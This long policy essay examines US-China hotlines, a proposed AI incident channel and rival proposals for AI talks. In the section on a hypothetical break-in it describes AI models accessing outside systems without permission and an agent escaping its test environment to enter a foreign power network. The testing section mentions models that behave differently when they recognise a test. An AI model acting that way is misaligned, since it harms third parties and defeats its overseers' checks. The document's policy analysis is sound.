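One of these messages served much the same purpose as an AI incident warning would. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked the ship by mistake and that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

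Kosygin had good reason to believe Johnson, because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and would soon have seen whether the aircraft attacked anyone. A false message would have deceived Kosygin for perhaps an hour and made him doubt everything Johnson sent afterwards.

The hotline could carry threats just as quickly. On 10 June Kosygin used it to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. The hotline probably prevented some misunderstandings, but both leaders already wanted to stay out of the war.

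### Unanswered calls to Beijing

Washington and Beijing agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998 and on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects their defence ministries, in 2008. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that Chinese officials did not answer calls on the presidential line after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence link went unused when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

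On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Kimmel recounts that Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the defence link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's Defence Ministry later said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. American and Chinese diplomats had already discussed the balloon, so the two governments could still communicate without the link they had built for crises.

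| | Washington-Moscow hotline | Defense Telephone Link | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1963 | 2008 | September 2026 |
| Users | National leaders | Defence ministries | Not announced |
| Form | Written messages | Calls, with 48 hours' notice | Not announced |
| Routine use | Hourly tests | Occasional scheduled calls | Not announced |
| In a crisis | Both sides used it in June 1967 | China did not take the call in February 2023 | No known use |

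The comparison is somewhat unfair to Beijing. In June 1967 other countries were fighting, and neither superpower had to explain harming the other. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 Washington and Beijing were in dispute with each other. A warning that terrorists had obtained a powerful model would be more like the 1967 case. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's networks, the conversation would be closer to those Beijing has refused.

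### Why Beijing may not answer

Chinese leaders may fear that a working hotline encourages risky behaviour. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. If a hotline makes a collision less likely to lead to war, the patrols become safer to continue. Beijing may prefer the Americans to worry about an accident, even though this leaves both sides in more danger while the patrols continue.

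China probably has more to gain from an AI incident channel than from a military hotline. A military hotline mainly protects US patrols near China, and China has no comparable patrols off California. But companies in both countries develop AI agents that could break into foreign systems by accident, and Beijing would presumably want to be told if an American agent did so. Chinese officials may still worry that American spies could use the channel to pass off any operation China discovered as a malfunction.

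Chinese officials may also lack the authority to speak. In a serious crisis only the top leaders can decide China's position, and an official who answers before they have done so may contradict them. China's defence minister does not command its armed forces, which answer to a commission chaired by Xi. Joe Biden said in June 2023 that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, the minister may have had little he could safely tell Austin.

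Refusing a call can also be a protest. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled several sets of military talks, and Karson and Koh see the unused phone link as part of the same protest. They recommend placing the AI channel in civilian agencies, which may be less exposed to such disputes.

Better design can solve only some of these problems. Beijing could authorise a duty officer in advance to confirm that a warning has arrived and pass it to technical staff, without taking any position on it. That would help if officials lacked the authority to reply, but not if Xi wanted them to stay silent.

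The two governments have not said whether they would use the AI channel if a military AI system malfunctioned, or rely on their planned memorandum on military crisis communication.

### A hypothetical break-in by an AI agent

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had acted on outside systems without permission. EconoTimes reports that one OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and testing, but that the company found no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records. Anthropic's cases involved real websites, some run by American government agencies. The company took about two months to detect and report one of these cases.

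Suppose an American company is testing an agent's ability to find software flaws. The agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Nobody told it to, and it does no damage.

| Stage | American developer | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | Thinks the test is running normally | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
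| The power company finds an intruder | Still unaware | Knows nothing | Knows that someone using American servers is in a power network |
| The developer reads its logs | Knows that its agent reached an address in China, but not everything it did there | Knows nothing until the developer reports | Cannot tell a spy from a criminal or an agent |
| The developer reports to Washington | Has told the government what it found | Has the company's account, and can find out whether American spies were in the same network | Still cannot identify the intruder |
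| Washington sends a warning | May still be investigating | Knows what it told Beijing and what it left out | Has an American claim that it was an accident |

At the second stage, the Chinese government has evidence of what looks like preparation for an attack on its electricity supply. It could respond by breaking into an American network. The developer could prevent this by explaining what happened, but it does not yet know that anything has happened. Once it finds out, its lawyers may advise it to finish the investigation before telling anyone.

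#### Whether Beijing would believe the warning

Timing would matter a great deal. Suppose the Chinese government expects that, of 100 American intrusions like this one, 70 would be spying and 30 would be accidents, and suppose the US government would report 15 of the 30 accidents.

A warning that arrives before the power company has noticed anything is very convincing, because spies have almost no reason to tell a victim to look for them. If spies sent such a warning in only one of their 70 operations, 15 of the 16 early warnings (94 per cent) would be honest.

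Once China has found the intruder, spies have a good reason to call it an accident. If American officials used this excuse in 30 of the 70 spying cases, only 15 of the 45 warnings would be honest. A warning would then raise the chance of an accident only slightly, from the 30 per cent that China assumed at the start to 33 per cent.

Even an early warning could be a trick, since a spy agency might sacrifice a minor operation to build trust or to distract from a more important one. But it would lose access each time, so it could not do this often.

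The channel would also make an honest government look guiltier if it gave no early warning. Of the remaining 84 intrusions, those without an early warning, 15 would be accidents, or about 18 per cent.

#### Why Washington might not send it

American officials might wait for better information, since a mistaken warning could embarrass them. But the longer they wait, the more likely the Chinese are to find the intruder themselves.

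American officials might also withhold a warning to protect their spies. If those spies were already in the power company's network, a warning would lead Chinese investigators to search it and perhaps find them. The US government would have to choose between protecting its spies and preventing a misunderstanding, and if it gave no warning, Beijing would not know why.

Washington would also have to expect public criticism, like the article on *Qiushi*'s website about the Hugging Face break-in. A private warning could provide material for another such article unless both governments agreed to keep warnings confidential.

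#### If the agent were Chinese

A Chinese company whose agent broke into an American power network would face many of the same choices. Local officials might also delay reporting the accident to Beijing for fear of blame, and senior leaders there might then have to decide whether to tell Washington. American officials, who have long accused China of hacking through contractors, would probably suspect the state was involved.

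Another problem is that several of the best Chinese models are open-weight. A company that runs its model on its own servers can read the logs after an incident, but a developer cannot see how other people use weights it has released. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, it is unclear whether this would count as an incident involving one of China's models, and Beijing might learn of it only from the victim.

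### What would make the channel informative

#### Agreed categories

Karson and Koh would limit the channel to risks that both countries share: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. The two governments would handle outside the channel any attacks they blamed on each other. This division makes sense once the facts are clear, but in the hypothetical case the Chinese government cannot tell at first which kind of incident it has found. It should be able to ask about an intrusion without first deciding who is responsible.

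They define an AI incident as an event that endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The OpenAI model's entry into the Australian service would probably not qualify. The break-in at the power company might not qualify either, because the agent does no damage, even though Beijing could mistake such an event for an attack.

A lower threshold would produce more warnings, and officials might stop reading them carefully. The governments could avoid this by grading incidents, so that urgent warnings go to a duty officer at once and minor cases go into a monthly exchange. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use and suggest adapting existing systems for classifying incidents, such as one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

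#### What a warning should contain

The Chinese government has little reason to trust a bare statement that an agent has escaped. A warning would be more useful if it gave the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agent used, what it was trying to do, and whether the developer had stopped it. The power company could check the time and addresses against its own records. These details would not prove that the break-in was an accident, but they would help the company remove the agent and find any copies. If the American government were spying, it would be reluctant to provide them.

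#### Routine messages

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments should get used to talking before the first crisis. Regular test messages are an easy way to start. They confirm that the equipment works and that someone is on duty, and they make silence easier to interpret. If Beijing answers a test every morning but ignores a warning one afternoon, Washington can be fairly sure that the silence is deliberate.

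Minor incidents would give officials better practice than tests. After exchanging reports on ten harmless incidents, each side would have some idea of how the other investigates and how accurate its first reports tend to be.

#### Technical staff

An official who receives a warning has to judge how serious it is and what to ask next. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department could run the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models from the leading companies. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. But the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators arranged the channel, and they would need people who can read an AI developer's logs.

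Washington and Beijing would also need to hear about incidents from their own companies in time to warn each other. Karson and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents, but they argue against waiting for one because the risks are growing quickly. Starting early does seem better, but if most warnings came late, each side could come to treat them as excuses.

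#### Review after an incident

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body of officials, companies and technical experts for the channel. The body would agree on definitions and review each incident afterwards. The country that received a warning could then check whether the first account was accurate, which would help it judge the next warning.

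Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They cite it as evidence that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides, but China cancelled these talks too after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024.

### Whether a warning exposes weakness

If a government warns a rival that a company has lost control of its AI agent, the warning may also reveal what an unreleased model can do or point to a flaw that the rival could use. American officials who believe that their country's security depends on its lead in AI may see sharing it as giving away military information.

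The objection is weaker for incidents that will become public anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own cases, so privately telling another government a few weeks earlier would have revealed little more than those accounts did. The victim may also find the intruder first and learn of the failure without hearing the explanation.

Officials can also limit what they disclose. The power company needs to know where to look for the agent, but not how it escaped or how the developer built it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even this.

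These answers do not work for every incident. Suppose criminals steal the files of an advanced American model. The theft would endanger both countries, and an early warning would help Chinese banks and power companies prepare. But Chinese intelligence agencies would also learn from the warning that people who might sell the files had them. Washington would probably try to recover the files first and warn Beijing only if it failed, by which time the criminals might already have used the model.

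## What the AI talks should lead to: competing proposals

American experts disagree about what the AI talks should produce. Some think talks mainly help Beijing stall, while others would keep talking but sign nothing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings want the two countries to exchange methods for testing AI models. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China under Biden, would seek limits on both countries once the United States has a larger lead. The most ambitious proposals would slow the development of frontier AI in both countries. Chinese experts agree with some of these ideas but see chips and open models differently.

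The American proposals depend on different answers to three questions.

| Proposal | Can outsiders check compliance? | Who gains while talks drag on? | Does sharing safety methods help a rival build better AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat talks as a stalling tactic | Doubtful | China | Probably, through theft |
| Talk but sign nothing | No | Neither, if nobody accepts limits | Not discussed |
| Exchange testing methods | Not necessary | Neither, because each side acts anyway | Sometimes, so share selectively |
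| Widen the American lead, then seek limits | Not yet | The United States, if it tightens chip controls | Beijing hopes that talks will bring it technology |
| Slow frontier AI together | Largely, by tracking chips | Neither, because the danger grows | Somewhat, but safety gains matter more |

### Whether talks help Beijing stall

If China is behind in AI but catching up, it gains whenever Washington puts off new restrictions to protect the talks. Kimmel reports that critics also point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking.

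Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Beijing summit, that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI, and that they see safety talks as a way to get technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told the news site Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines.

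But talks can stall American policy only if Washington waits for them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi, and Beijing kept talking. The administration has considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but has not done so. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) attributes the inaction to resistance from American technology companies, not to the talks. Officials may still have quietly dropped other measures to avoid upsetting Beijing.

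Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue lets each look responsible, gives them something to announce after a summit, and can delay binding rules that neither wants. If both do want this, the critics are right that the talks may be empty but wrong that only China benefits.

### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, a week before the Beijing summit, supports talks but warns against turning them into a formal agreement. It argues that such agreements restrain the governments that keep them, giving an advantage to those that leave openly or stay in and cheat. A government that leaves can build what it likes while its former partners are still adjusting. R Street thinks both dangers are severe for AI, because models are harder to measure than warships and a lawful research programme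 looks the same as an unlawful one. It would limit the talks to shared concerns, crisis channels and a common understanding of military AI.

#### The Washington Naval Treaty

R Street's example of open withdrawal is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan could have three-fifths of the American or British tonnage. Its delegates had asked for more, but American codebreakers had read their instructions and knew they would accept this ratio. R Street says the treaty worked for about a decade. Japan then withdrew in 1934 and built without limits, after the other countries had planned their navies around the treaty.

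This history weakens the case for treaties less than R Street suggests. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the limits applied until the end of 1936, so the other signatories had two years' warning. The United States had not built all the ships it was allowed, because Congress had not paid for them. The treaty also held Japan to a smaller fleet than it wanted at a time when Congress had little interest in an arms race.

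R Street could have made a stronger argument about bases. The United States had promised not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and both were poorly defended when Japan attacked in December 1941. Japan also hid the size of the giant battleships it began building in 1937.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. As R Street points out, the Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme. This is probably the best historical evidence against an AI agreement that nobody can check.

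Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence that the treaty put honest countries at a disadvantage. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States could rely on nuclear weapons. The cheating was also partly visible. After an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the US government suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the military cause in 1992. R Street also lists South Africa and Iraq as violators, although Iraq did not ratify the convention until 1991.

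#### Whether an unsigned promise is safer

The danger R Street describes also exists with informal promises, because a government that takes one seriously can fall behind a government that does not. The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 was not a treaty, yet it restrained American preparations more than Soviet ones. By contrast, the INF Treaty was binding and provided for inspections, and both sides destroyed the missiles it covered.

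R Street's argument is therefore strongest against promises that nobody can check, signed or not. Its claim that AI has nothing like naval tonnage is also open to challenge, because governments can count advanced chips. The number of chips limits what a developer can train, though it does not show what the developer is training.

### Exchanging testing methods

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because this protects its own people, whatever the other does. The talks would help by letting each side learn how the other tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

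Americans cannot simply trust Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, and Sheehan's proposal does not require them to. He argues that over several meetings, it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. An official who has never seen a proper test would struggle to answer detailed questions about one. Good answers would show that the other side understands the danger, though not that it will act on it.

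Singer compares AI testing to car crash tests, except that AI tests have few common standards and a model can change after release. He suggests starting with how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan named two harder subjects at a Brookings event in October: how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

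*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes regular exchanges between technical experts in government agencies, on subjects including hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would wait to define red lines until these exchanges had built some confidence, whereas the analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could already define them for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

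MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 Lima statement as a model. In their view, each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two negotiated only over when and how to say so.

#### When safety methods also improve capability

The main objection to these exchanges is that a safety method can also make AI more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this can happen.

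- A test of whether a model can hack computers can also serve as training material for hacking.
- Developers can train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The same method works whether the raters reward honesty or Communist Party ideology.
- Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

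A safer system may also encourage its owner to take more risks. During the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND reports that American officials were unwilling to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, if a safety method cut the risk of an accident by 25 per cent each time the Chinese military used AI, but led it to use AI twice as often, the expected number of accidents would rise by half.

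Sheehan accepts that some methods are too sensitive to share. He would share methods that mainly improve safety, such as a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer but only 2 per cent more capable. The rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either effect so precisely. Singer would exclude specialist biological knowledge and the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive information. He would also have AI companies advise on what to withhold, while remembering that they have commercial interests.

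RAND considers it safer to discuss non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risk or report incidents. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because Chinese regulations already require some of it. But an exchange about procedures would reveal less about whether either country's tests work. Much technical material is already public, including Shanghai AI Lab's reports on its tests, and discussing published methods would give away little.

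#### Disputes over copied models

American accusations that Chinese companies are copying American models make even limited exchanges harder to defend. White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models after Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice, according to the Center for American Progress.

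Distillation requires many answers from the model being copied. A company can collect them through an ordinary account or through intermediaries, without attending any government talks. An official who explains how to organise a red team does not provide such answers, but one who offers foreign researchers extensive access to a model might. The danger of distillation is therefore a good reason to restrict access to models, but not to refuse all discussion of testing. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to the most advanced American models off the agenda.

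Chinese institutions are also suspicious of American models. Tsinghua CISS reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. The centre warns that such actions by both countries could undermine the dialogue.

#### Whether parallel action is enough

The exchanges would also need suitable staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. A few officials could still compare methods informally, but they might not be able to answer questions about secret systems or change a company's practices.

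Parallel action also leaves the incentive to race in place. If a company believes that a three-month delay would let a Chinese rival overtake it, a better test will help it understand the danger but won't reduce the risk of being overtaken. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may be insufficient if the technology becomes more dangerous. The advantage of his approach is that both countries can begin without solving the problem of verification.

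### Limits after a wider American lead

McGuire believes China will not accept or keep serious limits while it thinks it can catch up. He considers three ways to change this. Washington could relax its chip controls and hope China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, or tighten the controls until China is much further behind. He favours the last, which he calls "maximum pressure", along with narrow safety talks.

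McGuire estimated before the Beijing summit that the United States was eight months ahead of China and could extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Chinese developers made up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them in other countries, or using American equipment to make their own. McGuire argues that if Washington stopped all this, Beijing would come to see American AI as a serious threat and would then have good reason to accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American AI.

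MacCarthy and Schonander present these limits as one of McGuire's goals for the dialogue. In his own essay, McGuire puts the limits later and writes that Trump should not seek a safety agreement in Beijing. His immediate advice is fairly close to theirs, since all three want narrow talks that exclude export controls.

McGuire's argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its SS-20 missiles after the United States had deployed missiles that Moscow wanted removed. He also argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis. The first binding agreements did come after it, but he overlooks the 1958 experts' report and the long halt in nuclear testing that followed.

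Other cases suggest that a country far behind will try to catch up before it negotiates. The Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969, when it had nearly matched the American missile force. Kimmel observes that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind, and sees this as the better comparison for AI. McGuire himself notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If the United States offered limits while it was two years ahead, they would see the offer that way.

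McGuire also says nobody could verify an agreement now. He expects better American AI would later let Washington detect violations, but does not explain how. It is also unclear why an American government with such a lead would accept limits on its own companies.

The recent trend makes the strategy look harder. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 per cent in May. McGuire can reply that Washington had not yet closed the gaps in its controls. The November rule on renting chips partly closes one gap, and its effect on Chinese models may take months to appear.

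### Pacing or pausing frontier development

The Center for American Progress argues that researchers mainly need more time to learn how to control advanced AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not say how pacing would work.

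The centre thinks Beijing may have a selfish reason to discuss this. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten that. Chinese leaders probably believe they can control their own companies, so they may be more afraid of an American company releasing a dangerous model too quickly.

Before the September talks, the centre recommended five steps:

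- a direct line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control

The governments agreed to the direct line and set a month for their next exchange. Neither September text defines a threat that would justify slowing down, includes a promise to publish research, or mentions pacing.

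The centre proposes that American companies publish safety research even if China does not, because Chinese developers could use it to make their open models safer. This is risky because some of the control methods in RAND's examples also make a model more useful. But keeping every such method secret could leave dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards, and those models could harm Americans too.

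On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The centre points out that Chinese cooperation might therefore change his answer, though he may only have been giving a convenient reason. Finding out would require asking Beijing whether it would pause.

#### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, is a much more detailed proposal. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group.

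The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its verification system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, and move nearly all the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries could monitor. The project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but the monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

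Under one proposal, the US and China would set the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using them to work on safety and other problems. Alexander argues that China might agree because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

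#### The risks of a slowdown

The plan's supporters acknowledge that it is risky. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. It also puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal at about 20 per cent. If these risks were independent, the deal would have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both. The co-author still prefers the deal to an unrestricted race, which the post gives a 20 per cent chance of leading to a great future.

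These are personal estimates, but they help show what the plan depends on. A collapsed deal could be worse than no deal if the two countries had built many more chips in the meantime. The scenario therefore places new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy its own data centres before the other captured them. It seems very unlikely that either country's legislature or ruling party would agree to this soon.

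The co-author also estimates how much different levels of openness would help secret projects.

| Level of openness | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Let isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from computing power. About two-thirds of the first half and a tenth of the second would leak, which gives 38 per cent. These numbers are rough, but they illustrate the trade-off. Outsiders need to know a good deal about how an AI system works to judge whether it is safe, and that knowledge also helps anyone trying to build one in secret.

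#### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less power to direct its companies.

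Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan mainly makes each country's AI work visible to the other. The two governments would still have to decide which practices to ban, and the stronger one could use what it learned to force its preferences on the other. Kimmel warns that China may see such a proposal as a hidden attempt to contain it. An American administration that considers the US lead in AI essential would also find enforced parity with China unattractive.

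Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The United States could then act without waiting for a treaty. But once Chinese companies had caught up, they would no longer need to copy American advances, and Washington would have to hope that Beijing also chose to slow down.

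### Chinese proposals

AI Safety China summarises three principles for cooperation that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published during the Beijing summit. Under *reciprocity*, the two countries would exchange methods for testing models, reporting incidents and detecting deepfakes. Under *bounded scope*, they would discuss only high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Under *openness*, they would include developing countries and not let a few technological powers run AI governance.

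Cai's first two principles are close to Sheehan's proposal and the Brookings one. But reciprocity could be stricter than Sheehan's parallel action, under which each country would improve safety whatever the other did. A Chinese official could cite reciprocity to withhold a method until Washington offered one of equal value. Openness would be harder to combine with technical talks, because people share sensitive tests less freely in a large group. The two governments could avoid this problem by discussing tests bilaterally and reporting general lessons to other countries.

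Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. American officials may find this hard to accept, since criminals can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a compromise: the two countries would work together to make open models more secure, and Washington would not press China to stop releasing them.

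Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends joint or parallel exercises in which officials practise responding to an AI emergency. These would let each government see how the other makes decisions, without either revealing how its models work. Xiao considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television set two conditions in an online post. The governments should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies. The broadcaster also asked why Washington did not first investigate companies such as Anthropic and require independent audits.

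The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met much of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from 2028. In June the federal government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company temporarily withdrew one of them from the market. But the administration's framework for reviewing new models is secret, so Beijing cannot easily check how strictly it is applied.

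Chinese and American experts differ most clearly over chips. Most American supporters of talks want to exclude export controls, and Singer and Sheehan explicitly reject trading chips for safety, but the Fudan University researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Both governments can indeed see whether Washington issues licences and whether companies deliver the chips. But a delivery would show only that Washington was willing to trade, not that either country was developing AI more safely.

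### Which topics have the best prospects

Kimmel's 2026 survey is a rare attempt to compare the views of people who have negotiated with China and people who work on AI safety. Besides the seven former American officials, Kimmel asked six participants in Track II or AI safety work about the same twelve topics. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

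Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials expected progress only on nuclear risk and on repairing open-source software, while the Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four areas came out ahead:

- AI that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
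- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials gave the first three no better than an even chance of progress, so a high combined score does not mean negotiators expect success. Software repair is also harder than its feasibility score suggests. Kimmel notes that it would require close cooperation, and a model that can find flaws to repair can also find them for an attack.

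The survey is too small to rank the topics with much confidence. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. Kimmel found both groups through professional contacts, and the Track II group also through referrals, so neither is a random sample. People who have spent years in failed negotiations may expect failure, while those who volunteer for Track II talks probably already believe in them. The officials were all American and could only guess what Beijing would accept.

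Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to find similar views of AI's risks and similar approaches to governing it. They found strong or moderate overlap on the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and the need to involve many kinds of organisation in governance.

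This method doesn't rely on a few people's impressions, but officials can use the same word for different aims, as they do with "controllable". The documents also predate the Trump administration's new AI policies and China's stronger statements of 2026. Overlap between the documents may show which subjects officials can discuss without offending each other, whereas Kimmel's participants were judging whether talks would change anything.

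The two studies therefore favour different starting points. The documents overlap on fairly ordinary problems such as unreliable systems, while Kimmel's participants prioritised weapons and terrorism. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposed agenda includes both. Officials might find it easier to begin with faulty AI software in a power station, because each side could describe its own failures without discussing weapons or revealing its most advanced models.
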